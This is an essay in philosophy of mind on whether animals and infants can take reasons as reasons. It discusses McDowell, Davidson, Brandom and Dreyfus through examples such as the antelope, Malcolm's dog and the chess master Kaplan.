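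Korsgaard allows that animals can have some self-awareness. In later work she gives the example of a tiger that stays downwind of its prey, and so must somehow keep track of its own position. A social animal that makes a gesture of submission keeps track of its own rank. She thinks animals lack awareness of the grounds of their beliefs and actions *as* grounds. She also distinguishes reason from intelligence, which lets an animal learn how things in the world are connected, for example that pushing a lever brings food. A rational animal looks inward and asks whether what it perceives really supports what it is about to believe or do.

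This view shares McDowell's picture of reflection but leaves open the possibility, at least in principle, that a creature without language might reflect. It also allows for failure to act on a recognised reason. As Marcus reports, Korsgaard insists that rage, grief or distraction can stop someone from being moved by a reason she recognises. A person who wants to be well and knows she must take her medicine may still not take it. An animal that lost interest in a means to its end would not have failed in the same way, unless it too had recognised that the end required the means.

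### How an infant gets across

McDowell says that human beings "are born mere animals" and "are transformed into thinkers and intentional agents" as they grow up. On this view, a newborn can no more take a reason as a reason than the antelope can. It is then hard to explain how a child gains this ability, because learning a language seems to require understanding what other people are doing, and that is the kind of understanding language was meant to make possible.

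One answer comes from Wittgenstein, who said that adults first train a child to use words. As *Training, Transformation and Education* (Bakhurst 2015) describes the usual account, the child at first conforms to the correct use of words without grasping why it is correct. Her understanding then grows until she has mastered the practice and can give reasons of her own. Meredith Williams, who developed this account, holds that a beginner's sounds count as judgements or requests only because adults treat them that way. But Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore complained that Wittgenstein never explained how training could teach anything to a creature that did not already have a mind. Saying that training differs from conditioning because it aims at correct use does not help much, since that describes the trainer's aim and not what the child can take in.

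Bakhurst agrees that training is the wrong model and draws a better one from the psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Michael Tomasello. In Vygotsky's example, an infant reaches for something too far away, her mother sees what she wants and hands it to her, and in time the infant comes to use the reach to point for her mother. The child plays an active part in this process. According to Tomasello, children begin to share attention and aims with another person at about their first birthday, before they rely on any conventions, and become comfortable with a group's norms only at about three. Bakhurst concludes that McDowell should revise his account of the transformation but need not give it up. Sebastian Rödl, a German philosopher, thinks the same facts about infancy refute the account.

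McDowell would probably resist going into the details. He meant second nature as a reminder of something everyone knows, that children grow up and learn to think, and has said that he feels misunderstood when people ask for a philosophical theory of it. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks that growing up must involve a miracle, but it does little to answer whether the child starts with nothing more than an antelope has.

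Bakhurst's repair also has a drawback. Tomasello holds that apes and infants can represent a situation and some possible actions, work through those actions without performing them, and keep track of how likely and how desirable each outcome is. Bakhurst sees no reason why McDowell could not accept this, because McDowell requires so much more for thought and intention. But suppose an ape is about to climb towards some fruit, pictures the branch breaking, and goes round another way. It has refrained from what it was about to do because of something it took into account. If that is not stepping back, McDowell needs to say what the ape's response lacks.

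### How the species got across

Richard Rorty thought that the theory of evolution leaves no room for a gulf between rational animals and others. Sachs (2011), in *The Shape of a Good Question*, quotes his description of an unbroken series of ever more complex adjustments to new stimuli, from amoebae in warming water through dancing bees and chess players to people who start scientific and political revolutions. Rorty admitted that explaining someone's reasons differs from explaining the motion of particles, but he did not think that this gap mattered more than others. We cannot translate talk of birds' mating habits into talk of particles either, and nobody draws philosophical conclusions from that.

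McDowell had already addressed this in *Mind and World*. He accepted that how animals with reason came to exist is a perfectly good question, but he distinguished an evolutionary account of why normal human beings acquire a second nature from an account of what it is to respond to meaning. Even a complete evolutionary account would not explain what responding to meaning is. He also thought that our ignorance of how human culture began gives us no reason to suppose that it came from outside nature. Sachs interprets this as a division of labour. Scientists explain how rational animals developed from other animals and emphasise the continuity between them, while philosophers describe what must be true of beings like us if we are to experience a world at all, and emphasise the break between rational animals and others.

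This is a good reply to Rorty. A gradual process can produce things that differ in kind. Bats evolved by many small steps from animals that could not fly, but there is still an important difference between a bat and a mole.

Jennifer Welchman's objection, which Sachs also discusses, is harder to answer in this way. She points out that some other animals have a second nature too. Dogs acquire one when people domesticate them, and something similar may be true of great apes and perhaps some whales and dolphins, whose young also need an upbringing. If a group of animals could introduce their young to some practices without words, the young might come to appreciate some reasons. They would then live in a space of reasons of their own, narrower than ours. Welchman takes experiments in which chimpanzees learned to use symbols as a model of how this could happen piece by piece.

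She offers a rival view of what it takes to appreciate a reason, so it does not help McDowell to distinguish this from the question of how the ability arose. Sachs's interpretation does not help him either, because we cannot infer what a chimpanzee lacks just from a description of what beings like us need to experience a world. We would also have to know whether wordless practices can teach an animal to assess a reason, and not only to act as the reason favours.

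### Whether stepping back needs language

To step back from its inclination to run, an antelope would have to register the rustle as something separate from the rustle's effect on it. It would also have to register the inclination, and be able to treat the inclination as misplaced if the rustle turned out not to support it.

Language helps with the separation. A person can use the sentence "there is a lion in the bushes" to assert something, but she can also ask whether it is true, suppose it for the sake of argument, or consider what would follow from it. In each case she can consider the thought without acting on it. An inner code of the kind Fodor proposed could also allow this, if an animal could use the same representation in both a belief and a mere supposition. The ape that pictures the branch breaking seems to do something like this. McDowell cannot answer by assuming Sellars's psychological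 nominalism, on which no creature is aware of facts before it has a language, because that is part of what he needs to establish.

Registering an inclination does not obviously take words either. People often notice that they are about to lose their temper before they have put it into words. But this kind of self-awareness cannot be enough to take a reason as a reason, though Korsgaard's account suggests that it is the important thing. An animal might detect its own fear as it detects a pain in its leg, and then have one more thing to react to. It would know that it felt like running but have no idea that the feeling could be unwarranted.

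McDowell's case for language is strongest on this last requirement. Like Gadamer, he can appeal to the way speakers correct one another. When a child shouts "lion!" at a log, others tell her that her alarm was unwarranted, and why. It is hard to think of anything that would teach an antelope as much about its own false alarms.

Even so, an animal can learn from its mistakes without being told about them. Suppose that an antelope has often bolted when the wind moved dry grass, and each time has lost its chance to drink. It may grow used to the sound and stop reacting. Or it may come to rely less on rustling as a sign of lions when the wind is up, while remaining just as ready to run from a lion that it smells. In the latter case it would have adjusted how much one kind of evidence counts. McDowell could still say that the antelope had only acquired a better-tuned inclination. To defend that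 claim, he would have to say what an animal without language could do that would count as more, or else admit that he had made language part of the definition of stepping back.

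## Davidson and Brandom: why thought might need speech

An antelope that learns to discount rustling on windy days has changed how it responds to evidence, but it may have no idea that it was ever wrong. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that no creature can think without the idea of being wrong, and that a creature can acquire this idea only by communicating with others in language. He held that animals have no beliefs, desires or intentions, whereas McDowell accepts that they have beliefs and even knowledge.

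Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature cannot have any thoughts unless it can interpret what someone else says. He did not think that thinking is silent speech, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

### The dog and the oak tree

The best-known example in this debate comes from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm said that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

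Davidson asked what exactly the dog is supposed to think. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, and it may also be the tree the cat climbed last time. For a person, each description gives a different belief, so the neighbour could believe that the cat went up the oak without knowing that the oak is the oldest tree. Davidson found it hard to make sense of asking which of these beliefs the dog has.

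Davidson argued that even if we say only that the dog's belief is about that tree, and leave open how the dog thinks of it, the dog must think of it in some way, and any way we suggest brings in further beliefs. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and can burn. He said there was no fixed list, but that without many beliefs like these there would be no reason to say the dog's belief was about a tree. This is his holism about belief, the view that what makes a belief the one it is depends partly on its relations to other beliefs. Since some of these relations are logical, a creature with any beliefs must be fairly consistent.

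It follows that we need to know about a very complex pattern of behaviour before we can attribute even one belief to a creature, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language show such a pattern. We need the pattern partly because any single action fits many combinations of belief and desire. In an example from Davidson's 1975 paper, a man pulls on both ends of a piece of string. He may be struggling against himself, but it is much simpler to suppose that he wants to break the string, and his other actions may show which is true. Davidson explained that Frank Ramsey had shown how a consistent pattern of choices could in principle fix both what someone believes and what they want. Animals make choices too, so speech has to add distinctions that choices cannot reveal, like the one between the oak and the oldest tree.

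Davidson conceded that we successfully explain what dogs and frogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and that we have no better general method. But an observer who knew no engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile the same way, by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, which would be useful but false. Davidson also admitted that many animals are far more like us than missiles are.

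### Beliefs coarser than ours

Even if English draws distinctions that mean nothing to the dog, the dog may still have a belief that no English sentence states exactly. It might expect trees to be solid and to stay in place, and cats to climb them and later come down. Since Davidson gave no fixed list of necessary beliefs, he cannot reject this set just because it leaves out soil and water. A three-year-old in a city may not know about those either. The dog's idea of a tree would differ from ours, but its belief about the cat could still be true or false, and in Malcolm's story it would be false.

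Davidson's own theory of how we report beliefs allows for this. He compared the sentences we use to report what people think with the numbers we use to record weights. He held that quite different sentences could report one person's thought equally well, just as we can record the same weight in pounds or kilos, and that this does not make the thought any less real. He also pointed out that some scales carry less information than others. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and any ten rising numbers would do as well, but talc really is softer than quartz. A dog's belief might likewise be a real state that our sentences can report only roughly.

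Davidson applied the comparison with the Mohs scale to simple languages, not to dogs, and he might have objected that a dog's behaviour has too little structure to measure on even a rough scale. That may be true, but the puzzle about the oldest tree does not establish it, and we would have to study dogs to find out.

In "Rational Animals", Davidson allows that holism suggests only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". In a later lecture, included in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he wrote that there is a continuum of cases and little point in deciding just where thought begins. He needed another argument to show that thought requires language.

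### Surprise and the idea of being wrong

This other argument, also in "Rational Animals", starts from surprise:

1. A creature with beliefs must be capable of being surprised about some things.
2. To be surprised, it must be aware of a contrast between what it believed and what it has now come to believe. This awareness is a belief about a belief, so the creature needs the concept of belief.
3. The concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be true or false. Whoever has it also has the concept of objective truth, of how things are regardless of what anyone believes.
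4. Only a creature that communicates in language can have the concept of objective truth.

Davidson gave the example of someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised about the coin, he has to realise that he was wrong, whereas a loud noise might merely startle him. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson contrasted this with an earthworm that eats poison. The poison just set off the worm's eating, so although an observer may call this a mistake, it is not one from the worm's point of view. Davidson reserved the word "concept" for creatures that can be mistaken from their own point of view, because otherwise we would have to say that sunflowers have the concepts of day and night.

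Davidson's view about surprise seems too demanding. A man who finds his pocket empty has to replace his belief that the coin is there with the belief that it isn't, and he may start looking for it on the table. For this he needs beliefs about the coin, but he does not obviously need a belief about his earlier belief. If Malcolm's dog sees the cat in the maple and runs over to it, the dog has likewise corrected an error, whether or not it realises that it made one.

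Davidson could answer that a thermostat also replaces one state with another as the room warms up, and nobody says it has corrected an error. Something must distinguish the dog from the thermostat, but it need not be the concept of error. A dog with a belief about the cat would have other expectations too, such as that the bark will smell of cat. When these fail, it might search elsewhere, or rely less on a passing glimpse next time. A thermostat does nothing like this, and experimenters can test whether a dog does.

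Most children speak in sentences well before about age four, when they begin to pass the standard spoken tests of whether they understand that someone can have a false belief. If those tests measure the concept of belief, Davidson has to conclude that a three-year-old who speaks in sentences has no beliefs. He might reply that a child can have the concept before she can use it in a test, and some experiments on infants support this. But if he requires less for having the concept, it becomes harder to show that a dog lacks it.

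Davidson discussed a case that raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet, who hatches on Earth and grows up alone and without language while we watch him through one-way mirrors. One day Arthur heats a piece of shiny metal and finds that he still cannot hammer it out. He tries again, paces about, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. But Arthur has never communicated with anyone, so if Davidson's theory is right, he cannot be surprised, whatever he does. It is hard to see any reason to say so apart from the theory itself.

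### Triangulation

Davidson knew that the last step of this argument was open to challenge. He thought that people who talk to each other have the idea of a shared world, because they can disagree only if they are talking about the same things. But he also had to show that nobody could acquire the idea of objective truth except by talking to others, and he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

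He offered an analogy with surveying instead. A person fixed to one spot can tell the direction of a distant object but often not its distance. If she can move, she can sight the object from two places and work out how far away it is. Davidson suggested that our sense of objectivity similarly comes from a triangle, formed by an object and two creatures that react to it and to each other. Language provides the line between the creatures.

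He later used the triangle to explain what thoughts are about. Suppose a child learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. Light from the table reaches her eyes, and her nerves respond. The same nerve activity would make her say "table" even if there were no table, so we need a reason to say that she is responding to the table and not to her nerves. Davidson answered that we and the child both naturally group tables together, and that we also find her responses to them similar. The table is the common cause of her response and ours. Without a second creature, he claimed, nothing would settle what she was responding to.

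The triangle also makes error possible. Each creature learns to expect a certain object when it sees the other react in a certain way, and sometimes the object isn't there.

Steven James defends the view that triangulation gives conditions a creature must meet to have the concept of objective truth. Ludwig argues in *Triangulation Triangulated* that it helps very little with the problem it is meant to solve. The surveying analogy supports Ludwig, because a surveyor can sight an object from two places without a partner. Similarly, a dog can look at something in the grass, walk round it and sniff it. Davidson would say that this only gives the dog more sensations, without settling what they are sensations of. But a creature learns about another's reactions through its senses too.

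Davidson accepted that animals can form triangles of this kind. Certain monkeys make one sound for a snake, another for an eagle and another for a lion, and the monkeys that hear them climb, run or hide accordingly. If a monkey hears the eagle call, looks up and sees an empty sky, its expectation has failed in the way he described. Yet he denied that monkeys have beliefs, because their calls do not express propositions. He said that only creatures that can communicate propositions can use the triangle to make judgements about the world. He had been unable to prove this connection between language and thought in "Rational Animals", and he now assumed it without further argument.

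Talking may not require as much as Davidson supposed, either. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, objects that Davidson recognised only one kind of communication, in which hearers assign meanings to a speaker's words. Gauker thinks people can use language to cooperate on a more basic level, relying on thinking in images. If Gauker is right, our ancestors could have talked to each other usefully before they had the concept of belief, and learning to talk would not have been enough to give them that concept.

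### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, a colleague of Sellars and McDowell at Pittsburgh, also ties concepts to language, but he begins with what people do when they make claims. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compared three things that respond reliably to their surroundings. A piece of iron rusts when it is wet, a parrot can learn to say "that's red" whenever someone shows it something red, and a person can say the same words on the same occasions. In a sense the iron sorts its surroundings into wet and dry, but nobody thinks it has the concept of wetness. Brandom thought the parrot has no more grasp of "red" than the iron has of "wet". But the person knows that calling something red commits her to other claims, such as that it has a colour and that it is not green.

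Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, distinguishes concepts that only label things, sorting them into groups, from concepts that describe them. A description has consequences, and other claims can support it or rule it out. He grants that many animals are sentient, but holds that concept use of the human kind, which he calls sapience, depends on concepts having this role in reasoning.

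Suppose that Ana and Ben are picking berries that they both know turn from green to red as they ripen. Ana looks at one and says, "That one's red." She has made a commitment, which means that Ben may hold her to the claim and to what follows from it, including that the berry is ripe. He also treats her as having an entitlement to the claim, or the right to make it, because people can usually tell the colour of a berry in front of them. Then Ana says, "Leave it, though, it isn't ripe yet." Ben answers, "But you said it was red." Given what they both know about the berries, her two claims are incompatible, meaning that anyone committed to one is not entitled to the other. Ben then points out that Ana is wearing tinted glasses. She is no longer entitled to say that the berry is red, although it may still be. She takes the glasses off, looks again and says, "Oh, it's green." Ben stops holding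 her to her first claim and drops anything he had accepted because of it.

Ben is doing what Brandom calls scorekeeping, which means keeping track of what he and Ana are each committed and entitled to. Almost every remark changes the score. Ben relies partly on his own beliefs to keep it. If he knows that the red berries on this bush are poisonous and Ana does not, then when she calls the berry red, he will take her to be committed to its being poisonous, even if she would deny it. Ana keeps score too, and her score may differ from his. On Brandom's view, understanding a claim means being able to keep score in this way. The parrot cannot keep score, and nobody can hold it to what it says.

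But a parrot that has learned one phrase is an easy case for Brandom. An antelope's responses are connected in ways that the parrot's are not. When it smells a lion, it may stop grazing, avoid the long grass and keep its calf close, then relax when it sees the lion lying beside a kill. Brandom could reply that these connections are only habits, because nobody treats the antelope as right or wrong to make them. The strength of that reply depends largely on what treating someone as right or wrong involves.

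### Where the norms come from

Commitments are normative because they concern what Ana ought to accept, whatever she goes on to say. Brandom explains them by how scorekeepers treat one another, so one may wonder whether a scorekeeper must already understand norms.

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom considered explaining norms in terms of punishment. He imagined a community that lets people enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree, and beats anyone who enters without one. An observer could describe the beating without mentioning norms. But the penalty might instead be losing the right to attend a festival, and then explaining one norm relies on another. Even a beating can be a mistake, if the person beaten did have a leaf. Brandom accepted that explanations of norms keep relying on further norms, and did not try to explain them in non-normative terms.

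Brandom can therefore describe what concept users do without explaining how anyone started doing it. This is no objection if he only wants to say what using concepts consists in, but it is more of a problem if he wants to show that creatures without language cannot have concepts. Similarly, one can explain the rules of chess without explaining how people came to play games. Ben can keep score only because he already grasps what follows from what. For Brandom, this grasp is know-how. People can tell good inferences from bad ones before they can say how they differ, and words such as "if" and "not" later let them say it.

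If people can have this know-how before they have the words to state it, perhaps a creature could have some of it without any words. If other monkeys hit a young monkey for taking food out of turn, it may learn what they will allow. Brandom could reply that such penalties apply to behaviour, whereas scorekeeping applies to claims, and that only a claim can serve as a premise. Even though monkeys make no claims, we would still need a reason to think that an unspoken thought could never serve as a premise.

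Both philosophers also describe intermediate stages. Brandom distinguishes several layers of concept use, each dependent on the simpler ones. The simplest concepts only label things, while others describe them. At a higher layer, a speaker can use a claim without asserting it, like "the berry is red" in "if the berry is red, it is ripe". Davidson ranked possible languages in a similar way. The simplest have only names and predicates, richer ones add "and" and "not", and the richest add "some" and "all". He thought the sophistication we associate with thought begins roughly at this last stage. Whether an animal has concepts then becomes a question of which stage it reaches, and neither ranking explains why it would need speech to go further.

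### Whether experience can justify a belief

McDowell, Davidson and Brandom all think that concepts, as they understand them, require language. They disagree about how perception supports the beliefs of language users.

Davidson held that only another belief can justify a belief. To defend this view, he considered someone who has the sensation of seeing a green light flash and comes to believe that a green light is flashing. If she also believes that she is having the sensation, this second belief might support the first. But he could not see how the sensation itself could, since explaining what caused a belief does not show that it is justified. He did not think this left us open to massive error, because in the simplest cases what a belief is about depends on what causes it, so our beliefs could not all be false.

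McDowell thought this left our beliefs with too little contact with the world. He holds that experience already involves concepts, so he can say that when a woman sees a lion by the water, seeing it is itself her reason for believing it is there.

Brandom agrees with Davidson that experience does not justify beliefs, and has remarked that "experience" is not one of his words. In his view, Ana's statement about the berry is a trained response like the parrot's, except that she understands what she is saying. Her entitlement to it comes from her reliability, which Ben can recognise even if she never thinks about it. This account works well from Ben's point of view but less well from Ana's. When she takes off her glasses and looks again, she takes herself to see that the berry is green, without considering how reliable she is.

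Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, argues that Brandom's view divides human awareness into two kinds that cannot contribute to each other, and that McDowell cannot make sense of concepts in experience as long as he ties concepts to the rational use of language. Temple recommends that both philosophers stop tying concepts to it.

The disagreement also affects how we compare ourselves with other animals. If Davidson or Brandom is right, an antelope's senses could work just as ours do, since even our own experiences do not give us reasons. Of the three, only McDowell has to say that we see differently from the antelope.

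## Dreyfus: skilled coping that needs no concepts

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, thought McDowell was wrong about perception because McDowell started from people who are thinking rather than people who are busy doing something. Dreyfus drew on Heidegger and on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who stressed how much of our understanding lies in what our bodies can do. In his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Dreyfus attacked the claim in *Mind and World* that human perception draws on concepts throughout. He argued that if it does, we have to deny that we share our more basic perceptual abilities with infants and the higher animals. He and McDowell argued about this until 2013.

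Dreyfus (2006), in *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, a published version of the address, compared knowledge to a building. He argued that philosophers had described the upper floors, where people make judgements and give reasons, but had ignored the ground floor, where people find their way about without doing either. He called this embodied or skilled coping, meaning fluent bodily activity in which someone responds to the situation without deliberating. He used the "Myth of the Mental" to name the idea that even this coping involves concepts.

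### What a situation invites

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what a thing offers an animal. A waterhole affords drinking to an antelope, and a door affords going out to a person. Affordances depend on the animal's size and skills but not on what it wants at the moment, so the door affords going out even to someone who wants to stay. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, contrasted affordances with "solicitations", which do depend on what one is doing. The waterhole always affords drinking, but it draws the antelope only when the antelope is thirsty. As a woman gets up to leave a room, her hand is already taking the shape of the doorknob, without her first noticing that the knob is round and choosing a grip to suit it. Dreyfus thought she does not see it as a doorknob at all, even implicitly.

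Dreyfus distinguished such movements from reflexes. The woman's hand is directed at the knob, the movement can succeed or fail, and she can break it off. He complained that McDowell could describe this only as a meaningless movement or as something she does for a reason, and that neither description fits. In *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus 2002), he had already made the more radical claim that we can explain learning and skilful action without supposing that the mind or brain represents anything.

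According to Dreyfus, we begin to use concepts when coping breaks down. Temple illustrates this with a door he uses every day. Usually he walks through it and could not say afterwards whether he touched the handle. If the handle is stiff, he notices and uses more force, but still makes no judgement about it. If the door is locked, he has to work out which key fits by trying each one and ruling it out. On Dreyfus's account, it is only at this point that there is a person thinking about an object with properties. Dreyfus took the idea from Heidegger, whose example was a hammer that turns out to be too heavy for the job. While the work goes well, the carpenter just hammers, without taking the hammer as anything.

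### The chess master who was adding numbers

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argue that even difficult skills eventually need less thought. They wrote the essay against the idea that a computer could become an expert by following experts' rules, and much of it describes how adults learn a skill. A novice driver follows a rule, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour. Later she listens to the engine. Then she learns to choose a goal and ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. With more practice she sees at once what she needs to achieve but still has to decide how, and finally she sees that too. On this view, an expert no longer uses the rules, even unconsciously, and responds to each situation as similar to some of the thousands she has met before.

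Stuart Dreyfus tried to show this with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Over a series of games he more than held his own.

If the adding occupied Kaplan's powers of analysis, he cannot also have been comparing many possible moves. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the view that skill is always rapid silent reasoning. But it involved only one player, and the brothers do not compare these games with games he played without adding.

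The experiment also leaves open whether Kaplan was using concepts. The brothers compare him to a politician who recognises faces in a receiving line, something almost anyone could do while adding. But a politician who sees that the next person is the mayor has presumably used the concept of a mayor, however quickly. Kaplan may likewise have seen at a glance that his opponent's king was exposed. The brothers say that chess players learn to recognise a weakened king's side. The experiment shows that Kaplan did not have to stop and think, but McDowell never said that using a concept requires doing so.

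Dreyfus wanted to show that coping is more basic than thought and makes it possible. The philosopher Dan Zahavi (2012) further points out, in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, that the chess players and fighter pilots Dreyfus also cited learned their skills with the help of concepts. They show at most that concepts can drop out later. To support the larger claim, Dreyfus needed creatures that had no concepts to begin with.

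### The second baseman who could not throw

Dreyfus's other famous example is Chuck Knoblauch, who played second base for the New York Yankees and lost the ability to throw reliably to first. Dreyfus thought Knoblauch had begun to attend to how he was throwing. In his view, an expert who pays attention to what he is doing generally falls back to being merely competent.

McDowell agreed that thinking had spoiled Knoblauch's throw but gave a different explanation, which Masters quotes in McDowell's defence in *Beyond Mythology*. A skilled player intends to throw the ball to first base. He has no separate intentions about his elbow and wrist, because he has learned to move them without such intentions. If he tries to control these movements deliberately, he throws worse. On this account, Knoblauch's reason was already involved when he threw well, because he meant to throw to first. It did harm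 only when he used it to control the details of the movement.

Dreyfus found this account of Knoblauch convincing. But he still thought that ordinary monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, is enough to break the flow.

Thinking may not have caused Knoblauch's bad throws, since he may have been afraid of another one, and the fear could have both spoiled his aim and made him think about his arm. Even if thinking was to blame, it would not follow that he had been throwing without concepts. A fluent speaker who starts attending to the position of her tongue will also stumble, but this does not show that she had been speaking without concepts. Dreyfus's own examples of absorbed activity include having a conversation and giving a lecture. Temple reports Joseph Rouse's observation that people in rapid conversation often discover what they have to say only when they say it. If someone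 can be absorbed in giving a lecture, then being absorbed does not exclude using concepts.

Dreyfus might answer that the lecturer's skilled coping is in her pace and gestures, and that the concepts belong only to what she is saying. He would then have to accept that concepts can operate during an absorbed performance without disrupting it, which is much of what McDowell wanted to show.

### McDowell's reply

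In "What Myth?" (2007), McDowell answered that the real myth is the idea that reason is detached, so that a person assesses a situation from outside and then directs her body to act. Dreyfus had first read him as saying that a wise person applies general principles to particular cases, but he admitted that this was a misreading. McDowell's view was that a person can show practical reason entirely in how she responds to the case in front of her.

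McDowell calls a capacity conceptual if what it takes in has a form that could be used in thought and speech. The woman leaving the room makes no judgement about the doorknob, but she is aware of it in a way that would let her make one. If she has no word for one of its features, she could still pick that feature out and find a word for it.

McDowell compared a woman catching a frisbee with a dog catching one. Both may leap and catch it without deliberating, but the woman is carrying out a practical concept, something like *catching this*, although she has no further concepts of what her arm is to do. Her catch therefore falls within the scope of her practical reason. The dog has no such concept. McDowell said much the same about a person and a cat that both go through an opening in a barrier. Using Gadamer's distinction, he said that the opening is part of an environment for the cat but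 part of a world for the person.

Even if the two catches look alike, McDowell can say that they differ because the woman knows what she is doing and could tell us, though she need not be able to tell us much. Dreyfus argued that a master at speed chess responds to perhaps hundreds of thousands of different layouts, which nobody could list or define. According to Temple, McDowell thinks it is enough for the master to know that she is responding to the position on the board.

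The distance people keep from one another is a harder case for McDowell, because most of us learn it by imitation without noticing. He conceded that someone who moves back a little, and when asked says she did not know she had moved, is not exercising her reason. Temple thinks he should not have conceded this, because she could equally have answered that she did not want to stand too close. But people are good at making up reasons for what they have just done, so her ability to give this reason would not show that she moved because of it.

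Dreyfus also objected in principle. He granted that adults can step back and think about what they are doing, but argued that people exercise an ability on particular occasions, and it does not follow that the ability is at work the rest of the time. "Capacities can't pervade anything," he wrote. But an ability can change what someone hears without any decision to use it. Someone who knows French cannot hear the French couple talking behind her on the train as making mere noise, even though she does nothing to understand them. Still, this shows only that conceptual abilities *could* shape absorbed coping. McDowell thinks they do because experience could not otherwise justify beliefs, but that is an argument about knowledge and is little help in understanding what it is like to reach for a doorknob.

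Dreyfus and McDowell agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. Dreyfus said that his coping is "mine in that I can break off doing it", and that he therefore takes responsibility for it. McDowell, too, requires only the ability to step back. They agreed that an adult has this ability, but disagreed about whether it affects her activity while she is not using it.

O'Connor's *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest* gives a reason to think that it does. If we cannot reconstruct absorbed actions in terms of reasons, we cannot ask whether someone was acting on bad ones. Suppose a shop assistant watches some customers more closely than others without noticing that she does. We may want to say that she is treating their appearance as a reason for suspicion, and that it is a poor reason. Dreyfus could hold her responsible for not stopping, but that is different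 from criticizing the reason she acted on.

### Whether coping is mindless

Dreyfus relied heavily on descriptions of what absorbed activity is like. He quoted Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote that when he runs after a streetcar there is no "I" in his experience, only the streetcar he has to catch. Dreyfus concluded that a totally absorbed person stops being a subject.

Zahavi doubts that Dreyfus had a settled view of whether the runner experiences anything. Dreyfus once compared a person coping well to a pilot guided by a radio beacon, who hears a signal only when straying off course and otherwise has "no experience at all". He also likened Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. Elsewhere he wrote that people feel the situation drawing their movements out of them. Dreyfus could not describe what coping is like if it involved no experience, and Zahavi argues that if it does involve experience,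 somebody must be having it.

Dreyfus also distrusted what people report afterwards, because he thought reflecting on coping transforms it. Zahavi asks how Dreyfus could know this, since he would need some other access to the original experience to compare it with the later report. Dreyfus could have appealed to behaviour alone, as in the experiment with Kaplan, but then he would have had to give up much of what he took from Sartre.

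Zahavi traces the trouble to an assumption Dreyfus shared with McDowell. Both used "mind" for concepts, thoughts and reasons, so when Dreyfus removed these from coping, he called what was left mindless. Zahavi proposes that the runner is minimally aware of running, without attending to or thinking about herself. He finds this view in Sartre's later work, and argues that such awareness needs neither concepts nor language, so infants and various animals can have it too.

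This account of the runner is attractive. If it is right, a fleeing antelope experiences its flight as well as carrying it out, but it does not follow that the antelope has reasons. Zahavi recognises that McDowell might accept all of this and call it irrelevant, because McDowell is concerned with how experience can justify our beliefs. Zahavi replies that nobody could have the kind of self-awareness that interests McDowell without first having the minimal kind.

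The philosopher Barbara Montero challenges Dreyfus's account of experts. In her essay "A Dancer Reflects", which Temple discusses, she rejects the principle that expert action is natural and effortless, and holds that it involves a great deal of effort and a kind of reflective awareness. She thinks Dreyfus overlooked this awareness because he assumed that all reflection is explicit thought in words. For instance, a dancer in the middle of a turn might sense that she is drifting and correct it without describing the turn to herself.

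Performers' reports about themselves are valuable evidence, but they differ. Dreyfus once heard a chess grandmaster say that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes makes a move before he has taken in the position. His report and the dancer's may both be accurate, since a few seconds at a chessboard leave less room for reflection than a dance rehearsed for weeks. The Dreyfus brothers had admitted that the best experts think before they act when they have time, though about whether their goal and intended action are right rather than about rules. If thought and skill can go together this often, Knoblauch looks like an unusual case rather than evidence of what thinking generally does to a skill.

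### Animals as copers without reasons

On Dreyfus's view, an antelope at a waterhole and a carpenter at his bench are doing the same sort of thing. The water draws the antelope when it is thirsty, and a rustle in the bushes drives it off. Dreyfus can say that this is more than a fixed response to a stimulus, because the antelope adjusts to the ground and to the animals around it, and may do so well or badly. But if its skill involves no representations, the antelope does not take itself to be in danger, so it cannot be mistaken about that. Melis and Monsó's standard requires such a representation, so by that standard Dreyfus's antelope does not respond to reasons.

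Dreyfus thus sees us as continuous with animals because much of what we do, like what they do, involves no reasons. McDowell distinguishes us from animals more sharply, yet he grants the antelope more than Dreyfus does, since he allows that it may have beliefs. Neither thinks that it responds to the rustle *as* a reason. They would disagree about McDowell's example of a person who jumps clear of a vehicle without thinking. For Dreyfus, she is no more concerned with reasons when she jumps than the antelope is.

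Even Dreyfus did not treat human and animal coping as completely continuous. In a note to his 2007 reply, he mentioned Heidegger's claim that human beings, unlike animals, always deal with things *as* things that are. He accepted this as a claim about the understanding of being behind everything we do, but denied that it describes our experience when we walk through a gap in a wall. It is hard to see how this understanding could set a person apart from a cat if it makes no difference to the experience of either.

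Bergamin (2016), in *In the Beginning was the Word*, defends a compromise closer to Dreyfus than to McDowell. Bergamin argues that human beings perceive many things through concepts they get from language, but also keep a non-conceptual awareness that they share with other animals. What we take in through practical activity must be translated before we can think it. McDowell could extend his objection to the Given to this view by asking how anything without conceptual form could make one translation correct and another wrong.

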